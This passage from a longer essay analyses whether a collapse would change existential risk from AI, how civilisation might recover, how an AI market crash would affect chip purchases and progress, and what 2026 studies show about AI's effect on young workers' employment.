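In the formulas, each attempt to build AI carries the same independent risk. But as a commenter pointed out, the risk may mostly reflect our ignorance of how hard alignment is. If alignment is either certain to work or certain to fail, and we just don't know which, a society that has succeeded once will succeed again.

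In intermediate cases, surviving the first run is evidence that the risk was low. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 32 per cent, an average of 17 per cent. Survival is more likely if the risk is 2 per cent, so after one success the average falls to about 14 per cent. A setback would still add risk, but less than the formulas suggest.

MacAskill accepted this but replied that the same doubt makes alignment work today less valuable, since that work achieves nothing if AI is bound to go well or bound to go badly. Another commenter answered that if AI is bound to go well, other disasters become the main threat to a good future.

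### If the collapse comes first

A collapse before superintelligence would postpone the first run instead of adding a second. If survivors were certain to recover and then handled AI exactly as well as we would, existential risk wouldn't change at all, however terrible the collapse was for the people who lived through it. Let v be the chance that civilisation recovers and p′ the risk it then faces. After a collapse, the existential risk is

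(1 − v) + v × p′.

If v is 97 per cent and p′ is 17 per cent, this comes to 19.5 per cent. The collapse would lower existential risk only if it made the next society careful enough to bring p′ below 14.4 per cent. The calculation leaves out the chance that the next society also collapses before it reaches superintelligence.

Rodriguez may have spent more time than anyone else on whether humanity would recover, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. In her study of survival, she thinks extinction within a generation is exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity dies and the infrastructure stays intact. She considers extinction still very unlikely if 90 per cent die and a nuclear winter follows, and fairly unlikely if 99.99 per cent die, leaving 800,000 people. She expects extinction to become more likely than not only when the number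 of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

Leftover food and supplies would last survivors between a year and a decade, long enough for many of them to learn to farm. Learning could be hard, since well-equipped European explorers have starved in places where local people lived comfortably. But one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers.

Survivors would also live in many separate groups. If 8 million people lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of all 800 dying out would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000, if the groups' fates were independent. A pathogen or a long winter that affected all the groups at once would make extinction more likely.

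### How long recovery might take

Rodriguez wrote her study of recovery in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts were probably wrong. She expects farming to return quickly, because people invented it independently in several places once the climate had settled after the last ice age. Industry is harder to predict because it arose only once, in Britain. Her best guess is that an industrial revolution takes 10,000 years on average after farming begins, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky.

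Survivors would have a head start. The world has 2.6 million libraries, including about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Survivors would also find machines to copy, though having an example doesn't always help. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries without knowing how to make the material. Rodriguez thinks these advantages, together with surviving institutions and values, would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster, so that it would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years if Britain's Industrial Revolution was a matter of luck.

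She puts the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 per cent. Her figures follow from treating recovery and natural extinction as random events and asking which comes first. If recovery takes T years on average and natural extinction takes L, the chance that recovery comes first is

L / (L + T).

The genus *Homo* has survived long enough to suggest that L is at least 870,000 years. If L is 870,000 years and T is 30,000 years, the chance of recovery is 97 per cent. The record of our own species alone guarantees only that L is above 14,000 years, and at that value, with the same T, the chance would be 32 per cent.

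The calculation also assumes that only natural extinction can prevent recovery, but survivors might remain stuck at a low level of technology. Rodriguez has become somewhat more worried about this, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

### Coal, scrap and repeated collapse

Recovery could be harder because people have already used the fuels and ores that were easiest to reach. Lewis Dartnell, who supervised Rodriguez's work and wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, told 80,000 Hours that survivors would have to take a different path from the industrial revolution. He thinks industry without fossil fuels might be possible but "extremely difficult", according to the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*. He suggests burning wood and using renewable energy for electricity, though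 this would support only a fairly small population.

Some Brazilian industry already uses charcoal instead of fossil fuels, as Dartnell notes in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* He also warns that solar panels lose about 1 per cent of their output a year and would be useless after a few generations. At that rate, a panel would still produce 37 per cent of its original output after a century, so the wiring and other equipment might fail first.

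Rodriguez is more optimistic about coal. In 2018 a single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. MacAskill has put the chance of recovery at 95 per cent or more with today's resources, but below 90 per cent if people first use up the easily reached fossil fuels. He once proposed buying a coal mine to keep its coal in the ground, and *Should we buy coal mines?* draws on consultations with more than ten experts about whether this was worth doing.

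Survivors could also melt down scrap metal instead of mining ore, but only if they recovered fairly soon. Steel rusts, and recycling wastes some metal. If a society recycled its metal every ten years and lost 5 per cent each time, half would be gone after about 130 years. In Rodriguez's slower scenarios, much of today's metal would rust away long before anyone needed it for industry.

The "fruit-picking" model extends this worry to repeated collapses. Each civilisation uses the resources that are easiest to reach, like people picking an apple tree from the bottom up, and leaves the next one a harder climb. Suppose the first civilisation needs N years to get through the time of perils, and each collapse multiplies that time by a friction factor f. If the yearly chance of collapse is h, the kth civilisation gets through with probability

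(1 − h)^(N × f^(k−1)).

The table shows the second civilisation's chances when N is 155 years. This is the time from the first nuclear weapons in 1945 to around 2100, based on the assumption that people will have a self-sustaining colony on Mars by about then and will be safe once they do.

| Friction (f) | Years needed the second time | Chance of success, 0.1% yearly risk | Chance of success, 0.3% yearly risk |
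| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 155 | 86% | 63% |
| 1.4 | 219 | 80% | 52% |
| 4 | 620 | 54% | 16% |
| 16 | 2,480 | 8% | less than 0.1% |

Today's civilisation has about 75 of those years left, so at a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent it has an 80 per cent chance of success. A collapse now would cut that chance by about a third if f is 1.4 and by four-fifths if f is 4. Nobody knows f even roughly, and the author offers these values only as illustrations. The author also accepts that the model is irrelevant if AI arrives within about a decade and then either kills everyone or solves humanity's other problems.

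Blanco and colleagues simulate ten possible futures over 1,000 years. One, "Ouroboros", comes from an earlier paper, *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024). In this scenario, oligarchs take power after an AI catastrophe and exploit the Earth until the next collapse. Society starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. It lies dormant for 70 years, recovers 35 per cent of the original stock, and collapses again after another 215 years. If it recovered 60 per cent instead, the second collapse would come after the simulated 1,000 years. In six of the seven scenarios prone to collapse, how fast society uses resources and what fraction it recovers matter most.

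The numbers in the simulation are assumed, not measured. Every recovery restores the same fraction of the original stock, so, unlike in the fruit-picking model, scarcity doesn't get worse with each collapse. Blanco and colleagues recommend seed vaults and "recovery kits" of essential knowledge, but the simulation provides little evidence on whether these would work. Technology has no effect on resources in its equations, so the amount of technology that survives a collapse hardly affects the results.

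### Would the next society be more careful?

People who rebuilt after an AI disaster might be more cautious than their predecessors. They would also know from the start that advanced AI was possible. A commenter on MacAskill's draft thought this would make AI easier to govern the second time, but could also lead people to invest in it earlier. If disasters lead to conflict, as Tomasik argues, rival states might use the knowledge to start an AI race earlier.

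MacAskill doubts that disasters teach lasting lessons, because he doesn't think the 1918 influenza pandemic made the world better prepared for Covid-19. A commenter countered that the response to Covid-19, including rapid vaccine development, would have been worse without experience of earlier pandemics. But people kept studying infectious diseases throughout the century between those pandemics. After a catastrophic setback, AI research would stop for at least a century, and nobody who remembered the disaster would be alive when the research resumed.

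Survivors might reject advanced technology altogether. Rodriguez thinks this could slow recovery slightly but not stop it, because to stop it, every group would have to keep rejecting the technology indefinitely. Any group that took the technology up again would gain wealth and better weapons.

It is also unclear whether the new society would be as humane as today's. MacAskill points out that the present world is unusually liberal and democratic for its level of technology, so a fresh start would probably produce something worse, though he doesn't consider this argument very strong. Rodriguez expects many values and institutions to survive, because some have already lasted through centuries of technological change. The outcome could also depend on where the survivors lived. After a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, for example, the politics of New Zealand or South America might shape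 the new society more than those of the United States or China. Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, was unsure whether a recovered civilisation would face more or less existential risk, but thought that efforts to improve it might be as worthwhile as work on the present one.

How bad a setback would be also depends on the kind of society that existed before it. Free societies with several centres of power may be more likely to suffer setbacks than a single world government, which would have no rivals to fight. If so, setbacks would more often destroy a good future than a bad one. But a setback could also bring down a tyranny that would otherwise have lasted indefinitely, and give the survivors' descendants another chance at freedom.

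## Whether a market crash or depression would stop AI development

A crash in the value of AI companies would be a far smaller shock than a catastrophic setback that stopped AI research for a century or more. It is also much more likely, and by late 2026 many investors feared a crash. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October and had lost nearly 12 per cent a month later, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). It fell 5.5 per cent in one day after Democrats won the midterm elections, because investors expected tougher scrutiny of AI and delays to data centres. Later in November, companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion in value in a week, then partly recovered. These falls are much smaller than the dot-com bust of 2000–2002, when the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters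 of its value.

A crash on that scale could delay advanced AI and any help it might give against population decline or pandemics. The length of the delay would depend on who was paying for AI and which purchases they cut.

### How companies pay for AI

The biggest spenders have other profitable businesses. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had more than $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent in a year, and plan to spend $720–740 billion in the whole of 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, will spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027.

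These large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, used to pay for data centres mostly with their own cash, but now they also borrow heavily. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount. Hyperscalers also use data centres owned by separate companies, which borrow against a hyperscaler's lease or guarantee. The hyperscaler could end up paying these debts, even though they may not appear on its balance sheet. The Bank puts hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

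Smaller companies depend more on outside lenders and investors. CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, has borrowed billions of dollars against its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised money by selling shares, and Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market.

Some investors in AI developers are also their suppliers. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends the money on chips, the chipmaker gets a stake in the developer and a sale. If the developer then fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a customer. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 such circular deals. They involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

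### What a crash would cut first

A company keeps its cash when its share price falls, but it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and lenders become nervous. Companies that need new money every few months would therefore suffer first. Even before the November sell-off, higher interest rates had made it harder for smaller AI firms to raise funds, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026).

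Loans against chips would be especially vulnerable. If a company borrowed $7 billion against chips that cost $10 billion, and their resale value then halved, the lender would be owed $2 billion more than the chips were worth. It probably wouldn't finance the next order.

Share prices on 4 December gave some idea of the likely order, after a report that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months at $50 billion a year. CoreWeave fell 12.2 per cent and its competitor Nebius 11.5 per cent, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*. Oracle, which has a $300 billion data centre contract with OpenAI, fell 9.5 per cent. Anthropic rose 4.1 per cent, which suggests investors were more worried about OpenAI and its suppliers than about overall demand for AI.

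Developers without profits would probably cut next. They can shrink training runs and research at short notice, whereas contracts make it harder to stop work on a half-finished data centre. The hyperscalers could keep spending longest, since their customers would go on buying advertising, cloud storage and household goods.

### The official warnings

In October 2026 the IMF named an AI-driven market correction as one of three growing risks to the financial system, along with rising government bond yields and cyberattacks. Its stress test models a severe downturn rather than an AI crash in particular. In the test, banks holding 22 per cent of the world's bank assets fell short of the capital that regulators require, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. The IMF doesn't expect a crash, but even its forecast of 3.1 per cent world growth in 2026 assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate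 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*).

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing increasingly "complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one market is now more likely to spread to others. It also found the November falls had done little damage outside AI shares. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, had listed profits arriving late and public trust weakening among the dangers, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

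Governments would have less room to respond than after earlier crashes. In 2001 the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5 to 1.75 per cent. In early December 2026 traders expected it to raise rates because of high inflation, and the American government was paying about 5 per cent to borrow for ten years, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). A deep slump would probably bring inflation down and let the Fed cut rates, but high public debt would still limit government spending.

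### Fewer new chips

A crash would reduce purchases of new chips without destroying the ones already in use. Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales had always grown at that rate, each year's sales would be 0.4 times the next year's, and total computing power would be

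S × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = S / 0.6,

where S is the computing power sold in the past year. The past year's chips would then provide 60 per cent of the total. With today's total set at 100, the table shows how it would grow if no chips wore out.

| New purchases, in computing power | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
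| Half of what they would have been | 175 | 363 | 831 |
| Half of the past year's level, every year | 130 | 160 | 190 |
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even if purchases fell to half their past level, the world would have 30 per cent more computing power a year later. The longer-term delay would depend on whether purchases kept growing. If they kept growing but were half of what they would have been, the world would be about eight months behind where it would otherwise be after three years, and never more than nine, because halving purchases sets them back by one doubling time. If they stayed at half the past year's level, the world would be more than two years behind after three years, and would fall further behind every year.

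Computing capacity for running AI agents has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) counts all chips sold to date and attributes the increase largely to newer designs. If a crash halved the capacity that would be added over the coming year at that pace, the total would still reach 2.8 times today's level.

AI chips wear out or become obsolete, often within three to five years. If all of them lasted four years, the third row's total would be about 150 instead of 190 after three years, and 120 after four. The same money buys more computing power each year, which would offset some of this loss. Old chips could therefore keep AI going through a short crash but not a ten-year depression.

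### Cheap computing power

If demand fell, the owners of existing data centres would have to lower their prices. Suppose buying a chip costs $1 for each hour of its working life, and running it costs another 30 cents an hour. A company would need to expect to charge at least $1.30 an hour before buying the chip, but once it owned the chip, renting it out at any price above 30 cents would be better than switching it off. The data centre's owners and lenders would lose heavily, while an AI developer renting the same chip could pay up to three-quarters less.

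Companies with cash could also buy up failed rivals. In the example above, a developer with a tenth of the world's computing power would have 25 units after a year without a crash. If purchases of computing power halved from the past year's level, the world would have 130 units. A developer that had doubled its share to a fifth by buying rivals would then have 26, slightly more than without the crash. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* suggests that such buyers might speed up their research, although it says a crash would probably delay AGI overall by frightening off more conventional investors.

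### Railways, fibre and chips

The optimistic view of crashes comes largely from the railways. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko told Transformer that British investors in the 1840s put more money into railways, relative to the size of the economy, than anyone has put into any other technology bubble. Many lost everything, but companies kept running nearly all the lines because fares covered the running costs. Major banks escaped, and Britain was left with the best railway network in the world. The American railway boom that ended in the panic of 1873 did more harm, because it led to a worldwide depression.

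In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. It was only doubling, so after three years it was 8 times as large rather than 1,000 times. Several companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost at least 90 per cent of their peak value. But the cables and their ducts lasted for decades, and internet companies later used them cheaply. Amazon's shares also fell by more than 90 per cent, though the company kept growing.

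AI chips won't last nearly as long. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, doubts that a glut of three-year-old chips would help newcomers, because established companies could still afford the latest ones. The Harvard economist Shane Greenstein adds that AI data centres are often far from users and poorly suited to other work. A reader of the Transformer article thought distance mattered little, since a signal takes about 0.05 seconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while a chatbot may take 0.5 seconds to begin its answer.

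Some of what AI investors have paid for would last longer than the rest. New power lines could serve other customers, and the trained models and the methods for building them don't wear out. An AI crash would leave behind more knowledge than the railway mania did, but less equipment that people could still use.

### How long would the delay be?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has warned that AI shares could crash and thinks a lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. A reader of his essay argued that AI is unusually sensitive to investment because money pays for computing power and researchers. Todd replied that share prices could fall without investment falling much, and that past spending had already "baked in" some growth, so the effects of a cut might take a couple of years to appear. By then, new advances could have attracted more money. The reader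 then became less worried about a spiral in which lower investment and slower progress reinforced each other.

However, Todd has become less confident that investment would hold up, because companies now borrow more of the money they invest and spend a larger share of their revenue on it. The growth he calls "baked in" also depends on companies finishing the projects they have ordered.

A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an online essay about how a crash would affect AI safety, expected a modest delay. They thought a burst bubble might leave the models of 2031 with as little as a third of the computing power they would otherwise have had. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the delay would be about 14 months. If growth had slowed to 40 per cent a year by then, the delay would be more than three years. Companies such as Google would survive and could hire researchers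 and take over data centre sites from failed competitors.

The commenter estimated that a leading developer could keep up with this slower path on yearly revenue of $40–80 billion, and called $50 billion by 2030 a very conservative forecast. OpenAI reached an annual rate of $50 billion by the autumn of 2026. Its revenue then stalled, but it remains within the range the commenter thought sufficient. Current spending plans are far larger, so revenue that could sustain AI progress might still be far too low to repay investors.

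The essay points out that AI could transform the economy and still be a bubble, because competition from cheap open models limits what the leading companies can charge. A crash could also happen because AI works so well that people lose their jobs and can't pay their mortgages, as in Citrini's scenario. Falling share prices would not mean that the technology had failed in either case.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has warned that AI progress could run into an unexpected obstacle first, and that investors who had counted on steady advances would then pull out. AI would slow down in that case too, but the original cause would be the obstacle rather than a lack of money, and a government rescue wouldn't remove it.

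A forecaster should therefore ask why a crash happened. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI progress is about to stall, and that a crash is 80 per cent likely if it does and 30 per cent likely if it doesn't. Seeing a crash would then raise the forecaster's estimate of the chance of a stall to 40 per cent. But if the crash plainly began with an election or a rise in interest rates, it is much weaker evidence about the technology. The November 2026 sell-off had this kind of cause, and METR was still finding exponential growth in some AI abilities that month.

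### Depression, war and pandemic

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders tried to put figures on such interruptions in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, each assuming that the earlier ones had been met. Five were technical: a 60 per cent chance of inventing the algorithms, 40 per cent of finding a way for AI to learn faster than people, 16 per cent of running it for less than $25 an hour, 60 per cent of building cheap and capable robots, and 46 per cent of producing enough chips and electricity. The other five were the chances of avoiding various causes of delay:

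| Possible cause of derailment | Chance of derailment by 2043 |
| --- | --- |
| War | 30% |
| Regulation | 30% |
| Pandemic | 10% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 10% |
| Severe depression | 5% |

The estimated chance of all ten conditions being met was 0.4 per cent. War, pandemic and depression had a combined 40 per cent chance of derailing AI, but leaving them out would have raised the final estimate only to 0.7 per cent, because the technical conditions lowered it far more. Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano, that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, also applies here.

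Several of the technical estimates now look much too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Chip sales have also grown enormously. Robots that can do most physical work cheaply do not yet exist, so AGI by the paper's demanding definition has not arrived.

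Faster progress also leaves less time for a disaster to interrupt it. If the 40 per cent risk from war, pandemic and depression were spread evenly over 20 years, the risk over the next four would be about 10 per cent, and the risk from depression alone would be only 1 per cent. Even a delay of several years could end well before 2043.

The war that began in Iran in February 2026 has been a partial test. The IMF expected oil prices to average 41 per cent more in 2026 than in 2025, yet its economists found that the AI boom was offsetting some of the damage. But the fighting was far from Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. A war there could stop the supply of new chips almost completely, as in the bottom row of the computing table.

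The 5 per cent figure for depression may now be too low, because AI investment has become large enough to help cause one. Gita Gopinath, a former IMF chief economist cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, estimated in 2025 that a crash like the dot-com bust would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth and $15 trillion belonging to foreign investors. A depression that began this way would coincide with the loss of AI funding, and companies could no longer rely on healthy businesses outside AI to pay for it.

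The Great Depression didn't stop industrial research. The economic historian Alexander Field calls the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of America's twentieth century, and manufacturers' research staff more than doubled between 1933 and 1940. Those laboratories were cheap compared with AI data centres, so a depression today would probably hurt the largest training runs more than work on better algorithms. Governments might also pay for AI themselves if they feared a rival. The China specialist Lizzi C. Lee thinks China is less exposed to a crash because its policy concentrates on using AI in factories, logistics and public services. If so, Washington could face more pressure to rescue American companies.

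### Safety funding, regulation and trust

A delay would give alignment researchers more time but perhaps less money. Todd pointed out that many people who donate to AI safety own AI shares or other assets that rise and fall with them. If half of safety funding came from these donors and their assets lost 60 per cent of their value, total funding would fall by 30 per cent, assuming that they gave the same share of their wealth. If AI was four years away and a crash delayed it by one year, five years of reduced funding would pay for as much work as 3.5 years at the old level, instead of 4. The delay would help only if the cut were smaller than 20 per cent, or if cheaper computing power and newly available researchers made up the difference.

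Credibility could be harder to recover. Todd expected that after a crash, people who had warned about AI would look like alarmists and new safety laws would be harder to pass. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that many people would dismiss talk of dangerous AI as a trick to raise share prices. It advises safety researchers to criticise companies that exaggerated and to connect their warnings to harm that AI already does, such as manipulating vulnerable users. The essay assumes that a bubble would prove language models were not a path to AGI. That assumption no longer looks safe, given how far the models have improved since. If a crash convinced the public of the same thing, governments might relax while capable models continued to improve.

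A crash could still lead to other kinds of regulation. Vamvakidis and Wu already recommend limits on banks' exposure to AI, and the Great Depression produced financial rules that lasted for decades. Households might demand more regulation if they had to pay for power stations that data centres no longer needed. American utilities plan to invest $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, though nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special electricity rates for large users such as data centres, partly to protect other customers. A bailout would cause further resentment. Odlyzko expects it to benefit mainly the rich and increase political polarisation. Voters angry about bailouts and electricity bills might support strict controls on AI companies, but those controls might not include safety tests for the models.

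## Whether job losses are outrunning society's ability to adjust

Turchin's revolts and Citrini's mortgage crisis both depend on AI taking jobs faster than people can find new ones, retrain or get help from the government. In late 2026 this wasn't happening in the United States as a whole. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November, though hiring had stalled. The clearest signs of trouble were among young people trying to start careers in occupations where AI is most useful.

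### How fast is too fast?

Suppose AI displaces a share d of the labour force every month, and displaced people take m months on average to find another job. Unemployment then eventually rises by

d × m.

For unemployment to rise from 4.0 per cent to the 10.2 per cent in Citrini's scenario, about 10.5 million more people would have to be out of work, in a labour force of about 170 million. To keep that many people unemployed, AI would have to displace about 1.8 million people a month if each needed six months to find work, or 0.9 million if each needed a year.

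Longer searches can therefore raise unemployment even if layoffs don't increase, as has already happened among young Canadians. *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labour market, attributes more than 89 per cent of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring rather than job losses. Young people in long-term unemployment can now be out of work for almost a year, more than twice as long as in 2023.

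Layoffs that companies blame on AI are far below these levels. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 in the United States from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals of all kinds in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the usual trend, though many of those would disappear if the AI boom ended.

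Company statements are an unreliable measure of job losses from AI. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, notes that firms sometimes blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons. Statements can also understate the losses, because a firm that stops recruiting has no layoffs to announce.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records can show these missing hires. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees of American firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorted occupations into fifths by how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations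 was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by 6 per cent, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by 4 per cent. The young workers' losses hardly affect the total because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths. Their shortfall over three and a half years comes to less than 1.2 per cent of all the jobs in the sample.

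The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the payroll data with records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users hand whole tasks to Claude, and did not fall in the same way where they use it to help with their own work. One possible reason is that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than experience, and new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge.

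Firms adjusted by hiring less. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found the same in France. Among people aged 21 to 29, permanent hires fell by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23 and 6 per cent respectively.

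A large fall in hiring can therefore leave employment almost unchanged. If an occupation with 1,000 workers used to have 100 hires and 100 departures a year, the French percentages would give it 72 hires and 77 departures. It would lose five workers a year, or 0.5 per cent, but someone looking for a first job would find 28 per cent fewer openings. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

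### Why the studies disagree

A Statistics Canada study reached a different result in late October 2026. It found "no broad evidence" of AI causing substantial falls in hiring or rises in job separations, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Youth hiring had fallen most in the jobs that AI affects least.

| Country and ages | What the study measured | Change in more exposed jobs | Change in less exposed jobs |
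| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 22–25 | Number employed | −11% | +10% |
| France, 21–29 | Permanent hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate | −6% (from 3.2 to 3.0) | −18% (from 4.0 to 3.3) |

Part of the disagreement comes from who is in the data. The Canadian age group includes teenagers looking for work in shops and restaurants, where hiring can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, mentions American tariffs and sudden changes in immigration. The American sample overrepresents large firms and leaves out part-time workers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked a national survey for 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2.2 percentage points and could have been zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*,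 they trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration.

The size of the decline also depends on the starting date. Hiring for coding jobs in Canada fell from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent after 2022, but it had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021. Mehdi thinks firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then cut back. In the American data, exposed jobs also did unusually well in 2020, but that advantage had disappeared by late 2022, and young workers' employment in those jobs then fell about 17 points further behind.

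Interest rates are another possible cause. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages firms from expanding. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. The adjustment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sensitivity figures predate 2020 and mainly reflect goods-producing industries.

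Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes more difference, cutting the gap to about 9 points. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of that effect.

INSEE (2026), France's statistical office, found that programming employment had been falling for two years in France and the United States while the industry's output was rising, and that young entrants bore most of the decline. The rising output makes weak demand for software an unlikely explanation. AI therefore probably accounts for some of the decline in youth hiring, though perhaps less than half of the headline gap in the American payroll data.

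Surveys of employers give mixed evidence about how AI will affect employment. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over three years. But Banque de France (2026) found that in euro-area manufacturing and services, heavy users of AI expected faster employment growth than other firms. Both findings could be right, because successful firms may adopt AI first and take business and jobs from their competitors.

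### How well can people adjust?

Some exposed workers could cope with losing their jobs much better than others. Brookings discusses research by Manning and Aguirre (2026), who considered workers' savings, age, transferable skills and the number of jobs nearby. They found that roughly 6 million of the about 37 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of jobs have little capacity to adapt, many of them in clerical work. This counts against Turchin's forecast in one respect, since lawyers and managers have more resources to fall back on than clerks.

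Even people who find new jobs can suffer lasting losses. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their firms shrank or closed were still earning about 25 per cent less several years later. Retraining programmes that choose suitable applicants and train them for particular jobs that employers need to fill have raised earnings by more than 10 per cent in randomised trials, but general training schemes have often achieved little. AI could also make a new skill obsolete by the time someone has learned it.

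Public support can work quickly if politicians agree to it. American unemployment reached nearly 15 per cent in April 2020, well above the level in Citrini's scenario. Congress sent out so much money that the share of Americans in poverty, after counting taxes and benefits, still fell from about 12 per cent in 2019 to 9 per cent in 2020. But that emergency was sudden and visible, and most people expected it to end. A slow fall in entry-level hiring is easier to ignore, and a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance.

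### Engels' pause

Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) measures how far wages lagged behind output in early industrial Britain. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent but real wages rose by only 12 per cent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

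Allen thinks new machinery made capital scarce and valuable, so owners took a larger share of income. They reinvested much of their profit, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to catch up. If he is right, the inequality financed the later growth, but several generations of workers died before they benefited from it.

Other historians dispute both the numbers and the explanation. Allen's wage figures come from Charles Feinstein, while Gregory Clark measured prices differently and found larger gains for workers. Nicholas Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because food and rent became more expensive relative to the goods the country produced. If money wages had risen 46 per cent, in line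 with output, but workers' living costs had risen 30 per cent relative to other prices, real wages would have risen only 12 per cent (1.46/1.30 = 1.12).

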